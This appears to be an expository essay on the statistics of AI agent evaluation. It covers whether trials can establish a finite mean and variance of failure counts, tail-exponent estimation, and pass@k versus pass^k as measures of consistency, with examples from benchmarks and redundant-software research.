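Language models can also get stuck within one attempt, as a search can. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined long reasoning that had gone wrong and found that 44.4% of the wrong commitments came in the first fifth of the text. Removing the mistake and everything after it, then continuing from there, led to a correct answer more often than keeping the mistake and trying to repair it later.

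But a restart also discards good work. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), continuing a model's existing reasoning beat starting again in all nine cases that allowed a comparison at equal budgets. The existing reasoning eventually succeeded in all of these cases, so they show what a restart loses when a run is on its way to an answer. A user watching a long run usually doesn't know whether it will reach an answer or is stuck.

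## Can limited trials show whether the mean and variance are finite?

The variance of any finite set of recorded failure counts is finite, so calculating it can't show whether the underlying variance is finite. We can see signs of an infinite variance only indirectly, when the sample variance keeps growing as data accumulate, mostly in jumps.

Failure counts in the Beta(1.5, 1.5) population have a tail exponent α of 1.5 and an infinite variance. When α is below 2, the sample variance of n tasks grows roughly like n^(2/α−1), so at α = 1.5 a thousand times as many tasks raise it about tenfold. In a typical batch of 1,000 tasks, the largest count is about 220, and that one task adds nearly 50 to the sample variance. In one such batch in twenty, the largest count is above about 1,250 and adds more than 1,500. In a typical batch of a million tasks, the largest count is about 22,000 and adds about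 480.

Yang, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring productivity dispersion*, show the same behaviour in company data. They pooled 4 million labour productivity figures and drew 20,000 subsamples of each size. The average standard deviation rose with subsample size at the rate expected for a tail exponent of 1.3. Among subsamples of equal size, the 95th percentile of the standard deviation was about ten times the 5th.

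An evaluator could watch for this growth in the sample variance, but the sample variance can also take a very long time to settle when the true variance is finite. For Beta(2.5, 2.5), X has a tail exponent of 2.5, so X² has a tail exponent of 1.25. Halving the typical error in the sample variance then takes 32 times as many tasks.

### Rare tasks that the trials miss

Collecting more data doesn't settle whether the mean and variance are finite, because a very small share of tasks can make them infinite. Suppose a system meets the criterion, and we replace a share ε of its tasks with tasks it can never solve. The mean and variance are now infinite. A random sample of n tasks contains none of the new ones with probability (1−ε)^n, which is at least 1 − nε. With 10,000 sampled tasks and one impossible task in 10 million, that probability is 99.9%. When the sample contains no impossible tasks,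 the evaluator sees the same results the system would have produced on the original tasks.

A procedure that passes the original system 90% of the time therefore passes the altered one at least 89.9% of the time. Since ε can be as small as we like, a procedure that passes each infinite-variance system at most 5% of the time also passes each finite-variance system at most 5% of the time. It does no better than ignoring the data and passing 5% of systems at random.

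Any group of tasks with an infinite variance could replace the impossible tasks in this argument, including Beta(0.5, 0.5), in which the system eventually solves every task. Trials can't establish an infinite variance either, because cutting off an infinite-variance distribution at a count that one task in 10 million would exceed makes the variance finite and hardly changes the data.

This kind of argument goes back to Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They considered a class of distributions with finite means in which every value of the mean occurs and every mixture of two members is also a member. If a test of whether the mean is zero has a false alarm rate of at most 5% throughout the class, its chance of detecting any other mean is also at most 5%. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*,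 a 2020 paper on a different testing problem, states the general condition. A hypothesis is untestable if distributions that satisfy it come arbitrarily close to distributions that don't, meaning that the two give almost the same probability to every event. *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) similarly proves that no test can tell whether a count has finitely or infinitely many possible values.

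Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, states that the theorem covers sampling plans that decide after each observation whether to continue, so an evaluator can't get around it by collecting data until the results look clear. The paper also states that no figure calculated from the sample can serve as an upper limit on the variance with any guaranteed level of confidence above zero.

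Even if the variance were known to be finite, a limited number of trials could still be too few to determine the mean. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) constructs pairs of finite-variance distributions that have different means but can't be distinguished using a sample of size n.

Failure counts can't be negative, so trials can give a lower confidence bound on their mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that this works for data with a lower limit because a rare value that the sample missed can only raise the mean. Trials can therefore show that a system averages at least five failures per task, but without further assumptions they can't show that it averages at most five.

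### Estimating the tail exponent

To draw further conclusions, statisticians assume something that excludes these rare groups, usually that the tail follows a single power law from some point within the data. They then need to determine whether the tail exponent is above 2.

The usual tool is the Hill estimator. If the tail is an exact power law above a threshold t, then the chance that X exceeds t·e^y, given that it exceeds t, is e^(−αy). The logarithm of X/t therefore has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/α. So the evaluator takes the h largest counts, averages ln(X/t) over them, and inverts the result:

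estimate of α = h / (sum of ln(X/t) over the h largest counts).

The relative error of the estimated exponent is about 1/√h, where h is the number of counts above the threshold. Suppose the estimate is 2.2 and the evaluator wants it to lie two standard errors above 2. The standard error at an exponent of 2 is 2/√h, so the evaluator needs 400 counts above the threshold. If the power law holds only for the hardest 1% of tasks, the evaluator needs 40,000 tasks and has to finish all of them.

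The main weakness of this estimate is its dependence on the threshold. If the threshold is too low, ordinary counts distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few data remain. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky point out that any estimator of the exponent has to use a fraction of the data that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the simulations in Trapani's *Testing for (In)Finite Moments* (2016), the best choice was to use n^(3/4)/ln n observations, or about 490 out of 100,000. An attempt budget also biases the estimate if the evaluator records abandoned tasks at the budget and applies the formula unchanged. The logarithms of those counts are then too small and the estimated exponent is too high, which makes the system more likely to pass.

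Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales also depends on where the power law begins. Suppose only one task in 10,000 in the earlier mixture comes from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and the rest come from Beta(2.5, 2.5). Between 10 and 100 failures, the slope gives a tail exponent of about 2.2, just as it would without the rare tasks, although the true exponent is 0.5. Zhan and colleagues fitted their decay rates over this same range.

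AI researchers often fit the line to −log(pass@k) instead. Kazdan and colleagues object that these points violate ordinary regression's assumption of independent errors with equal variance. A problem's pass@k estimates are all calculated from the same number of successes, so their errors are correlated. The errors also vary greatly in size. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. When Kazdan and colleagues extended such lines to large k, some of the lines predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

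### Trapani's randomised test

Trapani avoids the choice of threshold by testing the sample moment directly. The hypothesis under test is that the moment is infinite. For the variance, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate T, the average of X² divided by the square of the average of X, times 2/π. The division removes the unit of measurement, and the 2/π makes T equal to 1 for data from a normal curve centred on zero.
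2. Draw r random numbers from the standard normal curve, and multiply each by √(e^T).
3. Count how many of the products are below 1, and compare this with r/2. Do the same for −1.
4. Reject the hypothesis of an infinite variance if the counts are too far from half.

If the variance is infinite, T grows without limit as data accumulate. The products then spread so widely that 1 is very close to their centre, and about half of them fall below it (50.002% at T = 20). If the variance is finite, T approaches a fixed value and the share settles above 50%. At T = 2 it is about 64%. Trapani's preferred r is n^(4/5), so 10,000 tasks give about 1,600 random numbers, easily enough to distinguish 64% from 50%.

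Trapani simulated the version of the test for the fourth moment. With at least 500 observations from Student's t, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the test detected a finite moment more than half the time. Tests based on the Hill estimator did so less often. In small samples, Trapani's test wrongly indicated a finite moment too often when the tail exponent lay exactly on the border between finite and infinite moments.

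Trapani's test is consistent with the mixing argument. It assumes a tail close to a power law, and its error rate approaches the stated level as n grows for each such distribution separately. How large n must be depends on the distribution, which the evaluator doesn't know. The verdict also depends partly on random numbers the test draws, so two people with the same failure counts can reach different conclusions.

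Trapani warns that the test depends on the size of a sample moment, not on what happens at infinity, so it can misclassify the variance of failure counts. The earlier system that solved 99% of tasks at the first attempt and failed exactly 100 times on the rest has a variance of 99, but its T is about 64, so the test would treat its variance as infinite in any sample smaller than about 10^35 tasks. System B fails a million times on average, but its T is about 1.3, so the test would correctly classify its variance as finite.

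### Estimating the spread of difficulty

An evaluator can estimate how the success probability p varies across tasks and derive the tail of the failure-count distribution from that, without waiting for very long runs of failures. This works because, by the earlier theorems, the density of p near zero determines the tail exponent.

Schaeffer and colleagues built an estimator on this link. A task with no success in n attempts probably has a p below 1/n. The evaluator can't determine its exact value but does know how many such tasks there are. The estimator therefore fits a distribution from a chosen family, such as beta distributions rescaled to the observed range, to match the share of tasks in each interval, including the one from 0 to 1/n. The shape of the fitted curve near zero gives the exponent. On synthetic data with known exponents, the relative error was about a tenth of that from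 a straight-line fit. Equivalently, the estimator needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

Kazdan and colleagues found a flaw in the way this method groups tasks into intervals. When they applied it to tasks with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put too much weight near zero, which is the region that determines the exponent. They fit the number of successes directly instead. If p follows Beta(a, b), the chance of s successes in n attempts is

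P(s) = (n choose s) · B(s+a, n−s+b) / B(a, b),

and they choose the a and b that make the observed numbers most likely. This needs no intervals, and it allows a different number of attempts for each task.

They use that freedom to concentrate on hard tasks. They always make the next attempt on the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference to failure at large k, so further attempts to estimate it add little. Their forecasts from much smaller samples were more accurate than those of either older method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful prompts, each with 10,000 recorded attempts per item.

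A good forecast of pass@1,000 is not evidence that the variance is finite. In a beta distribution, the parameter *a* shapes the middle as well as the region near zero, so results on tasks of middling difficulty affect the estimate near zero. This is why the method needs so little data, but it also means the method can fail. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the difficulties don't follow a beta distribution, the forecast may not approach the true value even with unlimited attempts.

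### What n attempts per task can reveal

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, work out how much of this information comes from the assumed family and how much from the data. The mixing argument was about a limited number of tasks, whereas they ask what the evaluator could learn from an unlimited number of tasks, each attempted n times.

Let C be the number of successes in n independent attempts at a random task. The share of tasks with c successes is

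P(C = c) = (n choose c) · E[p^c (1−p)^(n−c)],

where E is the average over tasks. Multiplying out the bracket leaves only averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are the first n moments of p. Going the other way, the shares determine those moments, since E[C] = n·E[p], E[C(C−1)] = n(n−1)·E[p²], and so on. The shares and the first n moments therefore contain exactly the same information.

The chance of at least k failures is E[(1−p)^k], which depends on the first k moments of p. With n attempts per task, the data determine this chance for k up to n. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, two distributions of p can give the same shares but different chances of at least k failures. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the shares more precise, but only adding attempts per task provides further moments. The tail exponent depends on how the chance of at least k failures behaves as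 k goes to infinity, so no fixed number of attempts per task can identify it, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Three attempts per task cannot show whether the mean and variance of the failure count are finite. Suppose a quarter of the tasks show no successes, a quarter show one, a quarter two and a quarter three. We would expect these shares if the success probability p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and the mean failure count would then be infinite. But we would expect the same shares if p were 21.1% for half the tasks and 78.9% for the other half, and the failure count would then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 12.

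Singh and Singh do the same for 64 attempts. They replace the even spread with a finite set of values from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method for calculating integrals that is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. The smallest set that works has 33 values, of which the lowest is about 0.13%. Both populations produce the same distribution of successes over 64 attempts. With the even spread, the chance of k failures in a row is 1/(k+1), so the mean number of failures is infinite. With the finite set, that chance eventually falls exponentially, and the formulas for the mean and variance give about 7.2 failures and about 4,400. Zhan and colleagues would put the first system at the Limited Level and the second at the Autonomous Level, but an evaluator couldn't distinguish them even with a million tasks of 64 attempts each.

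Singh and Singh also give a smooth pair of distributions, so their result doesn't depend on difficulties taking 33 exact values. One density is 2p, with a tail exponent of 2 and a mean failure count of 1. The other differs from it by at most 1/4,290 at any point and gives exactly the same distribution of successes in 64 attempts, but its tail exponent is 1 and its mean failure count is infinite.

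The data do determine the answer if every task has the same p. With two or more attempts per task, the evaluator can calculate that E[p²] equals the square of E[p], which means p doesn't vary. Only one distribution of p is then possible, and it determines the chance of k failures for every k. The data can also determine the distribution when p takes only a few values. But in both cases the evaluator has to know the exact share of tasks with each number of successes. A finite number of tasks gives only estimates of these shares, and the sample could miss a rare group of hard tasks.

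The theorem is also about tasks drawn at random from a population. Repeated attempts on a fixed, labelled benchmark give information about each task's own p, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know about the next task.

### How much the missing moments matter in practice

Singh and Singh then measured the uncertainty on the 10,000-attempt records that Brown and colleagues had released. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true p and calculated the results they would get from an unlimited number of such tasks with only 16 or 64 attempts each. Then they found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with those results.

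| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts | Range consistent with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

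With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate is 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH. Much of this uncertainty comes from tasks whose success probability per attempt, p, is between about 1/1,000 and 1/16. These tasks rarely succeed in 16 attempts, so they are hard to distinguish from tasks the model cannot solve, but most would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

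With 64 attempts the ranges are narrow, so the theorem doesn't make every forecast useless. Someone with a budget of 1,000 attempts could learn a lot from 64. But these ranges assume unlimited tasks and stop at 1,000 failures, while the criterion depends mostly on the tail beyond that.

On GSM8K, one task out of 127 had a success rate of 0.13%, and all the others were above 20%. This gap makes the hard task easy to identify, so the results nearly determine the answer. The beta model does badly on the same data because a smooth curve fitted to 126 easy tasks assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. Given the results for 64 attempts, it predicted that about one task in 100,000 would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while Singh and Singh estimated about one in 480 from the full record. On the other three sets, the beta model predicted somewhat too many failures.

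Even 10,000 attempts per task did not settle whether the mean and variance are finite. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 tasks had no successes. If their success probability p is zero, as the observed rate suggests, the mean failure count is infinite. Singh and Singh also tried a common correction that adds half a success and half a failure to each task's record. This raises p for these tasks to about 1 in 20,000 and makes the variance on this benchmark finite. The two methods put the system at opposite levels of the criterion, although their estimates of failure at 1,000 attempts differ only modestly (71.3% and 67.8%).

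### One task and a uniform prior

The same sensitivity appears in the simplest Bayesian calculation. An evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and attempts a single task repeatedly. After s successes in n attempts, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by p^s (1−p)^(n−s), so the updated distribution is Beta(1+s, 1+n−s). The earlier formulas then give the mean and variance of the failure count in a new series of attempts at the task.

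After 100 failures and no success, the distribution is Beta(1, 101), and the predicted count has an infinite mean, which puts it at the Limited Level. With one success in 100 attempts, the distribution is Beta(2, 100), which gives a mean of 100 and an infinite variance. With two successes, it is Beta(3, 99), which gives a mean of 49.5 and a variance of about 7,500, and the prediction reaches the Autonomous Level.

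If the prior density of the success probability p behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, the updated density after s successes behaves like p^(a+s−1), so the tail exponent is a + s, regardless of the number of failures. With a uniform prior, one success in one attempt gives a mean failure count of 1 and an infinite variance. Two successes in a million attempts give a mean of about 500,000 but a finite variance, so the criterion would favour the second result.

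The exponent also depends directly on a, which comes from the prior. The table shows the results for two other beta priors, which are both symmetric around 50%, like the uniform prior.

| Successes in 100 attempts | Uniform prior: mean, variance | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior: mean, variance | Beta(2.5, 2.5) prior: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite, infinite | infinite, infinite | 68, 23,700 |
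| 1 | 100, infinite | 199, infinite | 41, 3,940 |
| 2 | 49.5, 7,500 | 66, 21,900 | 29, 1,540 |

An evaluator who starts with a Beta(2.5, 2.5) prior will already conclude before the first attempt that the variance is finite, and will still conclude this after 100 straight failures.

Excluding very small values of p doesn't remove the problem. If the prior is uniform between one in a million and 1, all moments are finite, and the predicted mean after 100 failures is about 870. Reducing the lower limit to one in a trillion raises the mean to about 2,270, and a hundred attempts can't show which limit to use.

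These infinite moments reflect the evaluator's uncertainty about p. If the task has a constant p above zero, its failure count is geometric and both moments are finite. Across a population of tasks, however, the density of p near zero is a property of the tasks themselves. When trials produce few or no successes on the hardest tasks, estimates of that density depend just as much on assumptions.

### Failure rates within the tested budget

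Trials can establish how often the system reaches a given limit on failed attempts. Suppose N tasks are drawn at random from the task population, and the system works on each until it succeeds or has failed K times. The number of tasks that reach K failures, Z, then follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability q = P(X ≥ K), the exceedance probability. This is true for any distribution of difficulty, and even if the system learns from its failures within a task, as long as it starts each task afresh.

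The Clopper–Pearson method turns Z into an exact 95% confidence interval for q. The upper limit is the value of q at which a result of Z or lower would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which a result of Z or higher would have that probability. If 3 of 1,000 tasks exhaust a budget of 100 attempts, the interval is 0.06% to 0.87%. The interval contains the true q at least 95% of the time for every N, so the method doesn't rely on large samples.

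If no task exhausts the budget, only the upper limit matters. At 95% confidence it solves (1−q)^N = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

If none of a thousand tasks exhausts its budget, the upper bound on q is therefore about 0.3%. The same formula works for repeated attempts at one task, where 100 failures and no success give an upper bound on p of about 2.95%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses it to calculate how many samples a language model must generate to have a given probability of revealing a passage of memorised training text.

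The evaluator can stop working on a task after the first success, so the test uses fewer attempts than the full budget. For Beta(1.5, 1.5) and a budget of 100 attempts per task, the average is about 3.5 attempts per task, so 1,000 tasks need about 3,500 attempts instead of 100,000.

The limits say much less about larger budgets. With independent attempts, Singh and Singh show that if q lies between a and b, then for any k above K,

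a^(k/K) ≤ P(X ≥ k) ≤ b.

The upper limit holds because a task that fails k times must first fail K times. The lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a quantity raised to a power above 1 is at least the average raised to that power. In the example with 3 exhausted budgets, the chance of 1,000 failures is between about 10^−32 and 0.87%. The evaluator can be confident that extra attempts won't raise the failure rate, but has to run them to show that they lower it.

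An evaluator can also bound the mean failure count capped at the budget. The capped count always has a finite variance, so its average has an ordinary standard error. Tang and Han's truncation method gives a confidence interval for the truncated mean even if the cap rises with the sample size, as long as the truncation is hard.

These methods give the user a number to compare with a requirement, instead of a verdict on whether the variance is finite. Verifying a strict requirement still takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 10,000 exhausts the budget, the evaluator needs to run about 30,000 tasks, none of which exhausts it. The limits also apply only to the set-up tested, because changing the prompt, the resource limit or the scorer changes p, as Singh and Singh point out.

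## Does low variance mean consistent results when a task is repeated?

Someone who gives an agent the same task every week wants it to succeed every week. The number of failures before the first success, X, can't show whether it will, because counting stops at that success. The relevant count is the number of failures in a fixed number of runs of one task. Low variance in that count doesn't mean the agent is consistent, and at a given average success rate, lower variance means the agent is less consistent.

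### The number of failures in n runs

Suppose we draw one task at random from the task population and run the agent on it n times, starting afresh each time. Let p be the agent's success probability on that task, with mean μ and variance τ² across the population. We call τ² the between-task variance.

A single run fails with probability 1−μ, so its outcome (0 or 1 failures) has a variance of μ(1−μ). Two runs of the same task share the same p, and both fail with probability E[(1−p)²], which equals (1−μ)² + τ². For two unrelated runs the probability would be (1−μ)². The covariance between two runs of the same task is therefore τ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and n runs form n(n−1) such pairs, so

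variance of failures in n runs = nμ(1−μ) + n(n−1)τ².

Milletarì and Kundu derive a more general version, for the average result over many tasks, by adding up the entries of a covariance matrix.

The second term appears only because the agent repeats one task. If the n runs were on n different tasks drawn at random, the variance would be nμ(1−μ) regardless of τ². A company that sends each task to its agent once therefore can't tell from the results how consistent the agent is.

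Consistency depends on the within-task variance, which is how much the outcome varies when the agent repeats the same task. This variance is p(1−p) for one task and averages μ(1−μ) − τ² over the population, where τ² is the between-task variance. The average within-task variance and the between-task variance therefore add up to μ(1−μ), which is fixed for a given μ. If an agent becomes more consistent while its accuracy stays the same, τ² must rise, which raises the variance of its failure count in n runs.

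### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have μ = 0.5. The between-task variance is 0 for the first agent and 0.25, the highest possible value, for the second.

Over two runs of one task, the hit-or-miss agent fails zero, one or two times with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its failure count has a variance of 0.5. The all-or-nothing agent fails either zero times or twice, each with probability 50%, so its variance is 1. It has twice the variance even though it always gives the same result when a task is repeated. Over ten runs, the variances are 2.5 and 25, respectively.

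The number of failures before the first success, X, gives yet another ranking of the agents. For the hit-or-miss agent, X has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so Zhan and colleagues would place it at the Autonomous Level. For the all-or-nothing agent, both are infinite because half of the tasks never succeed, which puts it at the Limited Level. The finite-variance criterion therefore favors an agent whose results are unpredictable from one run to the next over one whose results are completely predictable on any task it has already tried.

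### pass^k

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu credit it to τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. With independent attempts, pass^k is the average of p^k. For two attempts,

pass^2 = E[p²] = μ² + τ².

The matching result for pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is

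pass@2 = 1 − E[(1−p)²] = 1 − (1−μ)² − τ².

The sum of pass^2 and pass@2 is 2μ, so at a given average success rate, raising pass^2 lowers pass@2 by the same amount. Since pass@2 is also P(X < 2), an agent that becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate is more likely to fail at least twice before its first success.

The table compares the two agents with the three beta populations from earlier, all with an average success probability of 50%.

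| Distribution of p | Between-task variance | pass^2 | pass@2 | pass^5 | Level of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task (hit-or-miss) | 0 | 25% | 75% | 3% | Autonomous |
| Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 0.042 | 29% | 71% | 9% | Autonomous |
| Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.063 | 31% | 69% | 13% | Capable |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25% | Limited |
| 0 or 1 (all-or-nothing) | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Limited |

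The levels in this table run in the opposite order to consistency, but they don't always. If p is 1% on half of the tasks and 99% on the others, pass^2 is 49% and X still has a finite variance. If one task in a million is impossible and p is 50% on the rest, pass^2 is 25% and the mean of X is infinite. Rare tasks with p close to zero can determine the level, but they barely affect τ², because p can't differ from the average by more than 1.

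Evaluators estimate pass^k as they do pass@k, except that they count the groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Three successes in five runs give an estimate of 30% for pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate instead gives 36%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, because it in effect counts some runs twice. Raising the average success rate of a whole benchmark to the power k is a worse mistake. For the all-or-nothing agent, that would give a pass^5 of 3% instead of 50%.

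Consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two equally accurate models can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other unpredictably. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in response to the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, which they accept only in the limit of perfect accuracy. The more runs there are, the closer to perfect a model has to be before the difference becomes negligible. For a model with accuracy μ, pass^k lies between μ^k and μ. At 99% accuracy, pass^2 is between 98% and 99%, a difference few users would notice, but pass^100 can be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

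### Which measure suits which use

The count X and pass@k suit work in which one success is enough, a success can be recognised, and failed attempts do little harm. Searching for a proof that a computer can check is a good example. The hit-or-miss agent would prove every theorem, in two attempts on average, while the all-or-nothing agent would fail on half of them however many times it tried.

pass^k suits work in which every run counts. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. A second attempt can't repair this, since each attempt is a different customer's answer. The all-or-nothing agent would treat customers with the same request alike, although it might treat all of them wrongly.

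An all-or-nothing agent is also easy to manage, because one trial run shows whether it can do a task. In general, if one run of a task has succeeded, the chance that the next run succeeds is

pass^2/μ = μ + τ²/μ.

After the all-or-nothing agent succeeds at a task once, its chance of succeeding again is 100%, so a user can try every recurring task once, keep giving the agent the half that worked and give the other half to someone else. After the hit-or-miss agent succeeds once, its chance is still 50%, so the user can't find a task that is safe to hand over, however much they test.

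But a user with a dependable verifier can make the hit-or-miss agent consistent by letting it retry. With up to five retries per run, a run succeeds 98.4% of the time, and three runs in a row all succeed 95% of the time. Retries don't help the all-or-nothing agent. Zhan and colleagues' proposal best suits this setting, where failures can be detected and retried. When a system retries every task until it succeeds, runs differ only in how many attempts they take, so the distribution of X describes everything the user cares about. Their preference for the hit-or-miss agent is then reasonable, but it isn't when nobody can recognise a failure or when failed attempts have already affected a customer.

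### Programs that fail together

Software engineers encountered the same variance term in the 1980s. To protect against bugs, they had several teams independently write a program from the same specification, ran every version on each input, and took a majority vote of the outputs. If versions fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, a given pair should fail together on only one input in a million.

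Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent teams don't produce independent failures. They let θ(x) stand for the proportion of all the programs that teams might write which fail on input x. For two programs chosen at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + variance of θ.

This is the pass^2 identity with failures in place of successes. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, 10% of programs fail on each of these, and none fail on the rest. On average, a program fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs both fail on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

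In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model and showed that programs and inputs play interchangeable roles in it. Running one random program on two random inputs gives the same formula, with differences in quality between programs replacing differences in difficulty between inputs. They also let teams use different development methods, and found that this makes simultaneous failures less likely. With methods A and B, the variance of θ becomes the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which is smaller when programs built with the two methods tend to fail on different inputs. If the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

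Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. Each program's probability of failing on that input is therefore either 0 or 1, and θ lies between the two only because different teams make different mistakes. An AI agent may go wrong in a different way on each run, so running it again is more like hiring a new team.

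The model therefore also predicts what happens when an agent votes over its own runs. Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter and count the system as failing when a majority of versions fail. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, a vote over three runs raises the 90% to 97.2% and lowers the 30% to 21.6%. The average falls slightly, from 60% to 59.4%, while the within-task variance falls by about a third. Voting makes this agent more consistent, partly because it fails more often on the hard tasks.

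*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* notes that the variance of difficulty is hard to estimate for hand-written programs, which limits the model to conceptual use. The variance is much easier to estimate for agents, because running an agent again costs far less than having another team write the program. Two runs on each of many tasks are enough, since they give both μ and pass^2.

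### How consistent are agents?

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The agent passed 12 tasks every time, another 12 only some of the time, and 63 never. It passed 19.3% of individual runs. If every task had had that success probability, the agent would have passed about 57 tasks at least once and almost certainly none all five times, so the actual results were much closer to all-or-nothing.

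The variance of the scores, which include partial credit, was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between tasks account for 78% of the variation and chance for 22%. Most of the noise came from a few tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across its five runs, compared with 0.350 for tasks that moved between failing, partial and passing scores.

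The 78% depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the agent. If someone adds one impossible task to a benchmark for every task that the hit-or-miss agent can attempt, the between-task share of the variance rises from zero to a third, although the agent is no more dependable on any task than before.

Five passes in five runs also don't establish that an agent will pass nearly every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run passes all five 59% of the time, and five passes show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is above 55%. Such labels can change when the runs are repeated, as Sediqin and colleagues' own results show. In their runs on 87 tasks, 25.3% of the tasks moved between score bands. When they repeated 50 of these tasks, chosen at random within groups, with the same agent and settings, 23 (46%) moved, compared with an expected 13 or so.

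On those 50 tasks, the share that moved between bands ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More recent models had the same problem on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Across five agents, 68 of the 180 passes in the first recorded runs were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once in five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 passes.

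Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency of outcomes stayed low even as models became more accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but their overall reliability score, which covers consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, rose only a little. The newest models weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

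Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p−1)², which equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance. This measure gives 0 to the hit-or-miss agent and 1 to the all-or-nothing agent, as it should, but it also gives 1 to an agent that fails every task. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can reach a solution by more paths. That may be right, but small models could also score well by failing reliably. The researchers offer this second explanation for why some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks.

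The measure also depends on accuracy at the top of the scale. An agent with 90% accuracy scores at least 0.64 no matter how its failures are distributed, while one with 50% accuracy can score 0. Because the formula uses observed success rates, it overstates an erratic agent's consistency when there are only five runs, so the hit-or-miss agent would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Low scores across so many models are therefore fairly strong evidence of inconsistency, but small differences between models are hard to interpret without knowing their accuracy.

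### Why the same task turns out differently

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcomes varied between runs even when they set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero wherever a model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to the computing hardware and software, where rounding errors can depend on how busy the server is. They also found that an agent tended to use similar types of action from run to run but in a different order.

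In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested the possible causes of inconsistent results one at a time on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. Agent S3 with GPT-5, a strong agent, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks and in all ten runs on about 36%. Its results therefore varied between runs on about 42% of tasks.

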